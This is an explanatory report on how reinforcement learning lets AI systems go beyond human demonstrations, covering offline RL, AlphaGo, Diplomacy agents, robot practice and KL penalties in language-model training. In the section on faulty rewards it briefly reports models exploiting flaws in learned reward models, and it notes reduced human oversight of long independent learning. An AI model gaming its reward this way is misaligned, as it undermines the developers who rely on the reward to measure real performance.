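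### Failure in unfamiliar situations

Pessimism addresses actions that are rare in the data, but a policy can also fail by reaching a situation that is rare in the data. For example, a robot arm might approach a cup at a slightly wrong angle and knock it over. If no operator ever knocked the cup over, the data don't show how to recover, so staying close to what people did offers little guidance.

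Park and colleagues investigated how much this matters. They trained policies offline on six tasks, including a kitchen and three robot-hand tasks from D4RL, then let the policies continue learning through practice. As performance improved, they measured how far each policy's actions were from those of an expert in three groups of states:

- states in the training data
- similar states from recordings that they had kept out of training
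- states that the policy itself reached when it acted

In many of the tasks, practice brought the policy closer to the expert in the states the policy itself reached, but hardly changed its accuracy on the two groups of recorded states. Accuracy in the states it reached was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn nearly the best policy they can for familiar states, and that unfamiliar states are often the main obstacle.

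The measure is imperfect because an action can differ from the expert's and still be good, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues found that policies performed better when trained on recordings of less skilled behavior that covered more situations. In the maze, at the largest dataset size, the success rate rose from 65% with the most skilled data to 97% with the most varied. This fits the earlier results with noisy experts.

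Records of skilled people can be difficult to improve on partly because skilled people avoid most bad situations. A policy trained on these records that makes a small mistake soon has no relevant examples to follow. Weakening the penalty on poorly covered actions would not provide those examples, but designers could record people recovering from mistakes or let the system practise.

### Results since 2025

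The experiments above date from 2020 to 2024, so they are a poor guide to the best that offline methods can do now. More recent results are mixed. A conservative offline method beat the best clone in the 2025 Waymo comparison described at the beginning. But in the 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, two methods that use learned models did worse than plain cloning on long tasks with limited data.

Researchers still use the robomimic recordings to test new methods. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) applies offline reinforcement learning to 900 demonstrations from the six operators, covering the cube, can and nut tasks. The policy's only inputs are small images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, with no direct measurements of the robot's joint positions. This is a demanding test for offline methods, since CQL never succeeded on the can task when Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on camera images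 of the same operators' demonstrations.

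## What changes when the learner can practise for itself?

A learner that can practise can fill the gaps in its record. At the junction, where the record contains only 10 trials of the medium gap and one dart, it could run the missing trials in a simulator. But it has to try actions it does not yet rate highly. If it keeps subtracting 1/√n and always takes the action with the highest score, it will wait every time and learn nothing about the alternatives.

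Many online learners therefore add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. With a bonus of 1/√n, the scores start at 0.63 for waiting, 1.02 for the medium gap and 2.00 for darting, so the learner darts first. If each new dart earns 0.2 and each new medium gap earns 0.7, it darts six times in all and otherwise takes the medium gap. Six darts do no harm in a simulator, but on a public road any of them could end in a collision.

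A KL penalty does not shrink with practice. If its weight β is above about 0.022, the learner still waits more often than it takes the medium gap, even after thousands of trials have shown that the medium gap is better. By then the limit comes from the designers' choice of β, not from a lack of data.

### Go with and without human games

The board game Go suits this kind of practice because a computer can simulate it exactly and every game has a clear winner. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from practice. The first network was trained to predict people's moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. A second network started as a copy of the first and played against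 earlier versions of itself. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no penalty for departing from human play. After practising, it won more than 80% of its games against the first network.

During matches, AlphaGo also searched ahead, and the clone was better at suggesting moves for this search than the stronger, practised network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while practice concentrates on the single best one. The search gave each move a bonus proportional to its probability under the clone, divided by one plus the number of times the search had tried it. Human preferences determined which moves the search tried first, but their influence faded as evidence accumulated. AlphaGo could therefore still choose moves that people rarely play, such as move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol.

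AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play and repeated a cycle:

1. A network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these suggestions and estimates to look ahead 1,600 times, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
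4. The network learns to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game, which makes the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This clone chose the same move as professional players in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within a day. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero that practised for 40 days matched professionals 51.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network nevertheless predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the clone, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207.

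Other versions of AlphaGo started from human games and still surpassed human players. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, along with human games and hand-designed inputs, and beat leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human games may have held Master back, but we can't tell from the match how much of the difference was due to them and how much to the hand-designed inputs.

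### Searching while staying close to people

Practice can also make a system both stronger and more human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* with Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate players of a given rating. The strongest Maia imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of rating points below them. The researchers added a short search to each move, guided by the probabilities Maia assigns to moves. Such a search approximately maximises the expected result minus a KL penalty for departing from the model of human play. They did the same in Go, with a network trained on professional games. The table shows how often each version predicted the human move.

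| Strength of the human anchor | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

With some settings, the programs won more than 90% of games against the clone and predicted human moves better than it did. Good players calculate ahead, and a clone does not reproduce this well, which is probably why a moderate amount of search brings its moves closer to theirs. With a weak anchor, the search departs from human play, as AlphaGo Zero did. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people, so the win rates show only that an anchored system can greatly outplay its own anchor.

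### When the other players are people

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and self-play can in principle find a strategy that, on average, does not lose to anyone, however they play. Cooperation has no such guarantee, because groups can cooperate in many ways that work equally well, and a system that practises only with copies of itself may settle on conventions that people do not share. For example, self-taught cars could learn a rule for who goes first at a four-way stop that is safe among themselves, and still crash when they meet human drivers who follow a different rule.

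Diplomacy is a board game that tests this. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all of them reveal their moves at the same time. They usually need each other's support to make progress. In the *no-press* version they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent called Diplodocus that practises by self-play with a human anchor. Each simulated player i tries to maximise

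uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected score, πᵢ is its policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and τᵢ is a clone of human play. This is the usual KL penalty, with λ in place of β.

Unlike a simple anchored agent, Diplodocus uses several values of λ. When planning, it models each player's λ as anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, to allow for both cautious imitators and stronger, freer players. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. Scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 no possible advantage could make it favour an action that the clone rates a million times less likely than the usual one. At λ = 0.0001, an advantage of about 0.0014 is enough. The anchor therefore barely restrains the agent's final choice between the moves it considers. It mostly affects the agent's predictions of other players' moves, and which moves and positions the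 agent learns about in training.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result. The tournament also included BRBot, which had learned to play as well as possible against clones of people, and DORA, which had learned entirely by self-play from a random start. The table ranks the four agents among the 43 participants who played at least five games. An equal share of the points among seven players would be 14.3%.

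| Participant | Rank | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

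Starting from human data was not enough. In games among a varied group of agents, an agent that began as a clone and then practised without an anchor scored 15%, compared with 28–29% for Diplodocus, and its moves drifted away from human play during training. Self-play gave it plenty of new experience, but none with people. The anchor is still a design choice, but it provides information about human partners that self-play cannot.

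### Starting practice from pessimistic estimates

Practice is slower and riskier for robots than in a game, so designers often train a policy offline first and then let it practise. Pessimism makes the offline stage safer but can disrupt the online stage. For example, suppose offline training has pushed the estimated value of waiting at the junction down to 0.1, although its true value is 0.6. Waiting may still have the highest estimate, in which case the policy waits and does well. When it starts to practise, it tries darting and gets 0.2. Darting now looks twice as good as waiting, so the learner switches to it. Performance recovers only after further training raises the other estimates to realistic levels.

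Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found this pattern in CQL. Its estimated values were far too low after offline training and jumped when practice began, while performance fell and then recovered. Their correction changes one line, replacing CQL's two opposing pushes on the estimated values with

average of max(Q(s,a), V(s)) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s,a) over recorded actions

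where V(s) is the demonstrators' own value in state s, which the learner can estimate from the rewards they went on to collect. If Q is below V, lowering it further no longer reduces the first term, so the downward push stops. The drivers at the junction averaged 0.601. With that as the floor, the estimate for waiting stays near 0.6, and a dart that earns 0.2 does not look attractive.

On 11 simulated tasks, including maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks, Cal-QL averaged 44 out of 100 after offline training alone and 90 after practice. With the same amount of practice, CQL went from 42 to 71 and IQL from 50 to 69. On the pen-turning task, practice lowered CQL's score from 55 to 13 but raised Cal-QL's from 79 to 99. Switching off the pessimism when practice began lowered CQL's average from 42 to 29. A learner that practised without any recorded data scored only 4.

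The correction matters most when the record is narrow. In one maze, Cal-QL and CQL performed about equally after training on varied data. With data from a program that always took the same route, CQL's performance dropped at the start of practice and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. Records of skilled people tend to be narrow too, so the correction is likely to help a learner trained on them.

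### Robots that practise on real tasks

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and for most tasks the operator can take over briefly to correct it. A classifier uses the camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, but the objective contains no penalty for departing from them. Because later rewards count for less, training also favours finishing faster.

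On most tasks, the clones used for comparison had the same number of human demonstrations and corrections. The table shows results for some of the tasks and the average over all tasks.

| Task | Clone's success | HIL-SERL's success | Clone's time | HIL-SERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
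| Fit a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flip an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. Luo and colleagues call the resulting speeds super-human, but the times they report are only for robots. A clone's speed is indirect evidence of its operators' speed, since its training doesn't reward going faster. But operators are slower with a remote control than with their own hands. *SpeedTuning* (2026) notes that awkward controls limit the quality of demonstrations, and trains a separate policy solely to set how fast a cloned policy runs. A robot could therefore outpace every demonstration in its data and still be slower than a person working by hand.

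Human help was essential to these results. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested. With demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping an object, 48% of the time at inserting a memory card, and never at assembling a car dashboard. Practice provides new information only if the robot reaches the situations that matter, and random movements almost never assemble a dashboard.

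Later work suggests that perfect success rates do not carry over easily to other tasks. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), HIL-SERL succeeded only 10% of the time on an assembly task after 140 minutes, while a new method reached 62.5% in 122 minutes. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL failed at two tasks with cables, while its own method solved them. That method was only slightly faster than a good clone, averaging 5.46 seconds compared with 5.83 for a clone trained on 100 demonstrations and 7.73 for one trained on 20. Human corrections can also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because the robots are hard to control remotely.

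The methods above train a separate policy for each task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, applied practice to a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and written instructions, and its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their method, RECAP, repeats offline learning on a growing dataset:

1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with human corrections, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
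2. A second network learns from all the data so far to predict how long the task will take to complete, and so whether each action helped.
3. The robot model trains on every action, good or bad, with a label that shows whether it was better than expected. When the robot acts, the label is set to "better".

This method also keeps the new policy close to a reference, but the reference is the mixture of policies that produced the data, and it changes as the robot practises. Suppose each round uses the latest policy as its reference and can multiply the odds of a rare, better action by 10. If people take the action 1% of the time, the robot takes it about 9% of the time after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. RECAP keeps the old demonstrations in the mixture, which slows this increase. If the reference were fixed to human behaviour, the robot would stay at about 9%, because every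 round would start again from 1%.

Practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Amin and colleagues say one purpose of practice is to outperform humans operating the robot by remote control, but these figures don't show whether it did.

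### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, use results like these to argue that human data limit AI systems in three ways. Useful data are running out because strong systems have already learned most of what human data contain. The data also lack theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Finally, a system that reasons as people do may inherit their mistakes. One trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by the spirits in objects, and only experiments could have corrected it.

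Silver and Sutton see a further limit in rewards based on human judgement. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, the system cannot discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if people eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call this second kind of reward *grounded* because it measures the consequences of an action. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

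The argument is strongest for actions that nobody has taken. Its claim that systems trained on human data and ratings "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" is too strong. Without any new experience to learn from, the chess models trained by Zhang and colleagues outplayed the people they imitated by avoiding occasional blunders, and the models trained by Abreu and colleagues combined facts that no single expert knew all of.

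Diplomacy is another difficulty because DORA had unlimited experience of its own and still played no better than average with people. This is evidence against relying on self-play alone, but Silver and Sutton allow experience to include people. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, much of it with humans. HIL-SERL's failure without demonstrations shows that learning from experience may need human data to get started, which is compatible with the claim that it can later surpass the demonstrations.

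A more serious objection is that most of the successes come from problems with exact rules and a clear measure of success. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from simulations to open-ended real-world problems. They propose letting users guide how the system combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and exam results, and correcting the reward when people are unhappy with the outcome. This is only a sketch, and they concede that it does not guarantee good behaviour. Gerard Sans, in the blog post *Entry #3*, accuses them of dismissing profound challenges and relying on speculative language.

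They also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act independently for long periods, and that systems which think less like people may be harder to understand. But they expect the time needed for physical experiments to naturally slow progress.

By early 2026, Silver had founded a company to build a system that keeps learning from experience and discovers knowledge for itself. Part of this programme is already in use in robotics. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) says that reinforcement learning from deployed robots has recently become practical at scale, citing RECAP as its example. But RECAP starts from a large body of human demonstrations, then learns in separate rounds from attempts that people label and sometimes correct. Language models also start from human text before they practise on problems with checkable answers. The lifelong,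 largely independent learning that Silver and Sutton describe goes well beyond what either does.

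## How far does a KL penalty let a language model move from its human-trained starting point?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers first *pretrain* the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, then fine-tune it on good answers to typical requests. Both stages are forms of behaviour cloning.

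Reinforcement learning is usually the third training stage. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes the standard version. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then writes new answers, and training adjusts it to maximise its average reward minus the usual KL penalty, with weight β. The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from before this stage. As with actions A, B and C, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

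### Missing data, faulty rewards and unstable training

Li and Yan say that in most implementations, developers collect the comparisons only once. In that case, this penalty works much like offline pessimism. The reward model learns from judgements of a limited set of answers, so its scores for very different answers are guesses. If the reference model wrote the answers that people compared, staying close to it keeps the language model where the scores are most reliable.

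But a language model differs from the driver at the junction in two ways. The driver's record leaves it unclear what happens after a rare manoeuvre, whereas adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The model can also write an answer that appears nowhere in its data and have it scored immediately. If a program scores the answer by checking it, an unfamiliar answer is as easy to judge as a familiar one, so a sound checker removes the main reason for offline pessimism.

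Developers may still want a penalty because the reward is faulty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that long training against a learned preference reward can lead a model to exploit flaws in that reward. The model's developer, DeepSeek, therefore used such rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, states that a penalty also helps prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".

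Another reason for the penalty is stability. In experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), where the reward came only at the end of each attempt, removing the penalty made errors increase during training. But those models started from scratch, and the penalty kept each one close to a recent snapshot of itself rather than to a human-trained reference.

### The price of an unlikely answer

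Suppose the reference model does something with probability p, and training makes the model do it every time without changing the relative probabilities of the answers that do it. Each of those answers is then 1/p times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it equals ln(1/p) nats, which is the smallest divergence that makes the behaviour certain. Making it happen half the time requires a much smaller divergence.

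| Original probability | Cost of doing it every time | Cost of doing it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats | 0 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 3.9 nats |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats | 9.3 nats |

In the first row, a model drops half of what it used to do with a KL divergence of only 0.7 nats, so it can get rid of common mistakes without moving far from its starting point. Shifting to very rare behaviour also takes less divergence than it might seem, because the divergence grows only logarithmically with rarity. The behaviour in the last row is 48,500 times rarer than the one above it but requires only about twice the divergence.

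AlphaGo's move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. A policy tied to human play could therefore make the move every time in that position with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats there. Whether it would do so depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the move raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The best policy under the penalty then plays it more often than not only if β is below about 0.011. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee Sedol's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, so a choice with these odds is not necessarily beyond people.

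With a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same formula gives the minimum probability a correct answer must have under the starting model for the penalized model to give it at least half the time. Published experiments have used all four of these values of β, though with various kinds of reward.

| β | Rarest correct answer the best policy gives half the time |
|---|---|
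| 2 | 1 in 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.001 | 1 in 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

At the lower values of β, the penalty permits almost any behaviour that earns the reward. The harder problem is getting the model to produce such behaviour at all. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At fixed probabilities, a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 answers would appear about 530 times in such a run. One that occurs in 1 of every 485 million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing. The reward cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears, however small β is.

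The model's probabilities change during training, so it can reach some rare behaviours in stages. For example, once it has learned to check its work, it may start to write corrections it would almost never have written before. But this only helps if the intermediate steps also earn more reward.

The penalty matters more when the reward barely distinguishes an excellent answer from an ordinary one. If a reward model scores the excellent answer only 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.02 the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by 148. An answer that originally appeared 1 time in 10,000 then appears only 1.5% of the time.

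### Picking the best of n answers

Developers can also move away from the reference model without further training, by having it write n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence of this *best-of-n* method from the reference model is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the reference model's answers is selected only if the other n − 1 sampled answers all score lower, so selection makes it n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives the formula. If ties are possible, the divergence can be smaller, so the formula is then an upper bound.

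Picking the best of 16 answers from the reference model moves the output distribution at most 1.8 nats from that model, and picking the best of 10,000 moves it at most 8.2. Reaching 20 nats this way would take about 1.3 billion answers. A model that training has moved 20 nats is therefore far from its reference, although the distance does not measure whether its answers are better.

When a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, many answers tie, which can put the KL divergence from the reference model well below its upper bound. If the reference model is right once in 10,000 attempts, the best of 10,000 answers is right 63% of the time. The divergence is 5.2 nats, compared with an upper bound of 8.2.

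### Unusual ideas from ordinary tokens

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so an answer can be unlikely without containing any unlikely tokens. Suppose a proof depends on ten decisions, each of which the reference model gets right 40% of the time, as in the harder version of the ten-step task. A model that reliably gets all ten right diverges from the reference model by 0.92 nats per decision, or 9.2 nats in total, the same as for move 37.

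A new idea can work in the same way. A theorem that nobody has stated may consist entirely of familiar words and standard steps in a new order. The model can usually express the idea in many ways. If any wording will do, the KL penalty depends on the combined probability of all the wordings, which is higher than the probability of any one of them. A model of human text can therefore give some probability to ideas that no human has had, and reinforcement learning can raise that probability.

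The exception is an answer that the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero. Its probability stays at zero at every β, as with an action that people never take. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros usually come from an added filter, such as one that removes tokens below a probability cutoff. A 1% cutoff would rule out a single decision like move 37 but allow all ten steps of the proof.

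How far a model can move also depends on whether the penalty applies to the total divergence or to the average per token. Suppose a model diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats at each token. The total is 10 nats for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 100 nats for one of 10,000. At β = 0.02, a penalty on the total subtracts 0.2 from the shorter answer's reward and 2 from the longer one's. A penalty on the average subtracts the same amount from both.

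DeepSeek points out that penalising the total KL divergence over an answer can discourage long answers, which is a problem when a model needs space to reason. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the company's GRPO training method, puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward and averages it over the tokens in each answer. CatalyticMLLM also uses an average. Long answers can then diverge much further in total from the starting model, because an average of 0.02 nats per token allows 20 nats over 1,000 tokens and 200 over 10,000.

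KL coefficients from different projects are difficult to compare because some apply to the average KL per token and others to the total over the answer. For a 1,000-token answer, a coefficient of 0.001 on the average is equivalent to 0.000001 on the total. The scale of the reward matters too, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question.

Developers also estimate the divergence, because calculating it exactly at each token requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the common estimates. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, used ln α, where α is how many times more likely the sampled token is under the new model than under the reference. This estimate is correct on average but can be negative for a single token. DeepSeekMath used 1/α + ln α − 1, which has the same average and is never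 negative.

### Rewarding exploration outside the starting model

A low coefficient permits a better answer but does not help the model find it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary sampling can fail to find it. The paper studies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In online DPO, the model writes two answers, a person or another AI system picks the better one, and the model learns from that choice.

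The proof uses a problem with two possible answers, in which the reference model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion rounds at β = 0.005. A lower β makes the worst case harder because even rarer answers become worth giving, and sampling takes longer to find them.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) changes one line of the method. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the reference model writes the other. The new model learns from the comparison and also lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. This shifts probability towards answers the reference model rarely gives, much as an uncertainty bonus leads a learner to try the dart at the junction. If the unfamiliar answers are poor, later comparisons correct the mistake.

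XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies the model might learn, not on how well the reference model covers them. In the two-answer problem, a dataset split equally between the answers covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 2, even if the reference model almost never gives the better answer.

Xie, Foster and colleagues suggest that exploration of this kind could lead to "novel, potentially super-human capabilities". They argue that people can often recognise a correct proof or program that they could not have written. If so, a model could keep proposing answers and learn from people's judgements until it surpassed them. XPO explores to gather missing information, but it still has a KL penalty towards the original model, which developers set separately to limit how far the model may move.

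The experiments are a modest test of this idea. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three rounds, using another AI model as the judge.

| Test | Before training | DPO without exploration | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO did slightly better on all three, but the researchers warn that retraining with different random seeds can change win rates by 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gains from exploration could be due to chance. None of these tests compares the model with the best people.

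Later theoretical papers identified weaknesses in XPO's exploration. Li and Yan note that if the reference model nearly always gives a poor answer, almost any new answer will beat it, so the comparisons provide little information about which new answer is best. They prove that this can delay learning for a very long time, though the shortfall they guarantee is small, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, criticise XPO's guarantee for weakening when some answers are much better than others. If the best answer beats the worst 99% of the time, the bound on the shortfall includes a factor of about 9,800. Gaps this large can easily occur on questions with a single correct answer.

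Both groups propose comparing the model with an improved version of itself instead of with the original reference model. Li and Yan use the policy from the previous round, while Chen and colleagues update the comparison model at intervals. This makes the comparisons more informative, but both methods still penalize KL divergence from the original reference model.

### From preference training to verifiable rewards

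The strength of the KL penalty affected answer quality in InstructGPT, an early example of preference training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI tested different coefficients and had people rate the answers. Values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Removing the penalty gave poor results even though the training also included text from the pretraining data, and so did raising the coefficient to 2.

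Developers often used weaker KL penalties when they turned to problems with checkable answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that they also use these penalties when training reasoning models without a reward model. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, released in January 2025. It skipped fine-tuning on human demonstrations because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration, then trained the pretrained model with a KL coefficient of 0.001. R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added human-style examples when it trained R1.

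DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, to balance exploration against stability. This divided the 10,400 training steps into 26 stretches. If the model reached the best policy under the penalty in each stretch, its answers' original probabilities would be multiplied by exp(reward/β) 26 times. A single stretch with β divided by 26, or about 0.00004, would have the same result. Resetting the reference therefore limits how quickly the model changes but lets it move much further from its human-trained starting point.

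Two months later, ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models without a KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model can diverge greatly from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so "this restriction is not necessary". This describes what happens during training more than it explains why the divergence is safe. A better justification is that DAPO rewards answers that match a known solution and so avoids the flaws of a learned reward model.

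DAPO, which removed the KL penalty, raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 50%, from 30% with a standard version of GRPO. But the published breakdown attributes the improvement to other changes and does not include a separate test of removing the penalty, so the result is weak evidence that the penalty had been holding the model back.

Without the penalty, other restraints such as *clipping* can remain. GRPO and DAPO use clipping to remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion after each batch of new answers. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the incentive disappears, whereas one at 90% can rise to nearly 100%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% so that rare tokens can rise faster. At that rate, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 still needs about 35 batches to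 reach 50%. Clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so it slows the model's departure from human behaviour but doesn't set a final limit.

Other papers have followed DAPO, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) instead reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can improve performance. DeepSeek also made training more stable by correcting its estimate of the KL divergence to account for sampled answers coming from a slightly older version of the model.

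Reports from 2026 show no single standard for the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the KL coefficient to 0 and relies on clipping. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, also removes the penalty, but only because its two GPUs did not have enough memory to hold a reference model as well. Its choice is therefore not evidence that the penalty limits performance.

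*ReviewGuard* (2026) uses a high KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation in a model that reviews scientific papers. There is no simple test of whether a review is right, so the reward is harder to trust than an answer key. *Euston* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 to train a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, and a program checks each verdict. A penalty this weak lets the model move far from its reference, so the developers consider it essential to test the model's general abilities separately.

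These 2026 projects are small and may not reflect practice at the leading companies. DAPO's developers complained in 2025 that such companies concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models.

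## Has reinforcement learning taken language models beyond their starting model, and beyond people?

Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's score by teaching it to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Since 2025, researchers have disputed which of these happens when the reward is verifiable (a program checks the answer). Whether the resulting models surpass people is a separate question, because a model can improve far beyond its starting point and still be worse than an expert, or surpass everyone just by becoming more reliable at what it could already do.

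### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure in this dispute is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The measure is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and when k is large it shows how many problems the model can solve, even if only rarely.

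Training can raise a model's accuracy with one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. It scores 5% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40. The model now scores 54% with one attempt and only 60% with 256.

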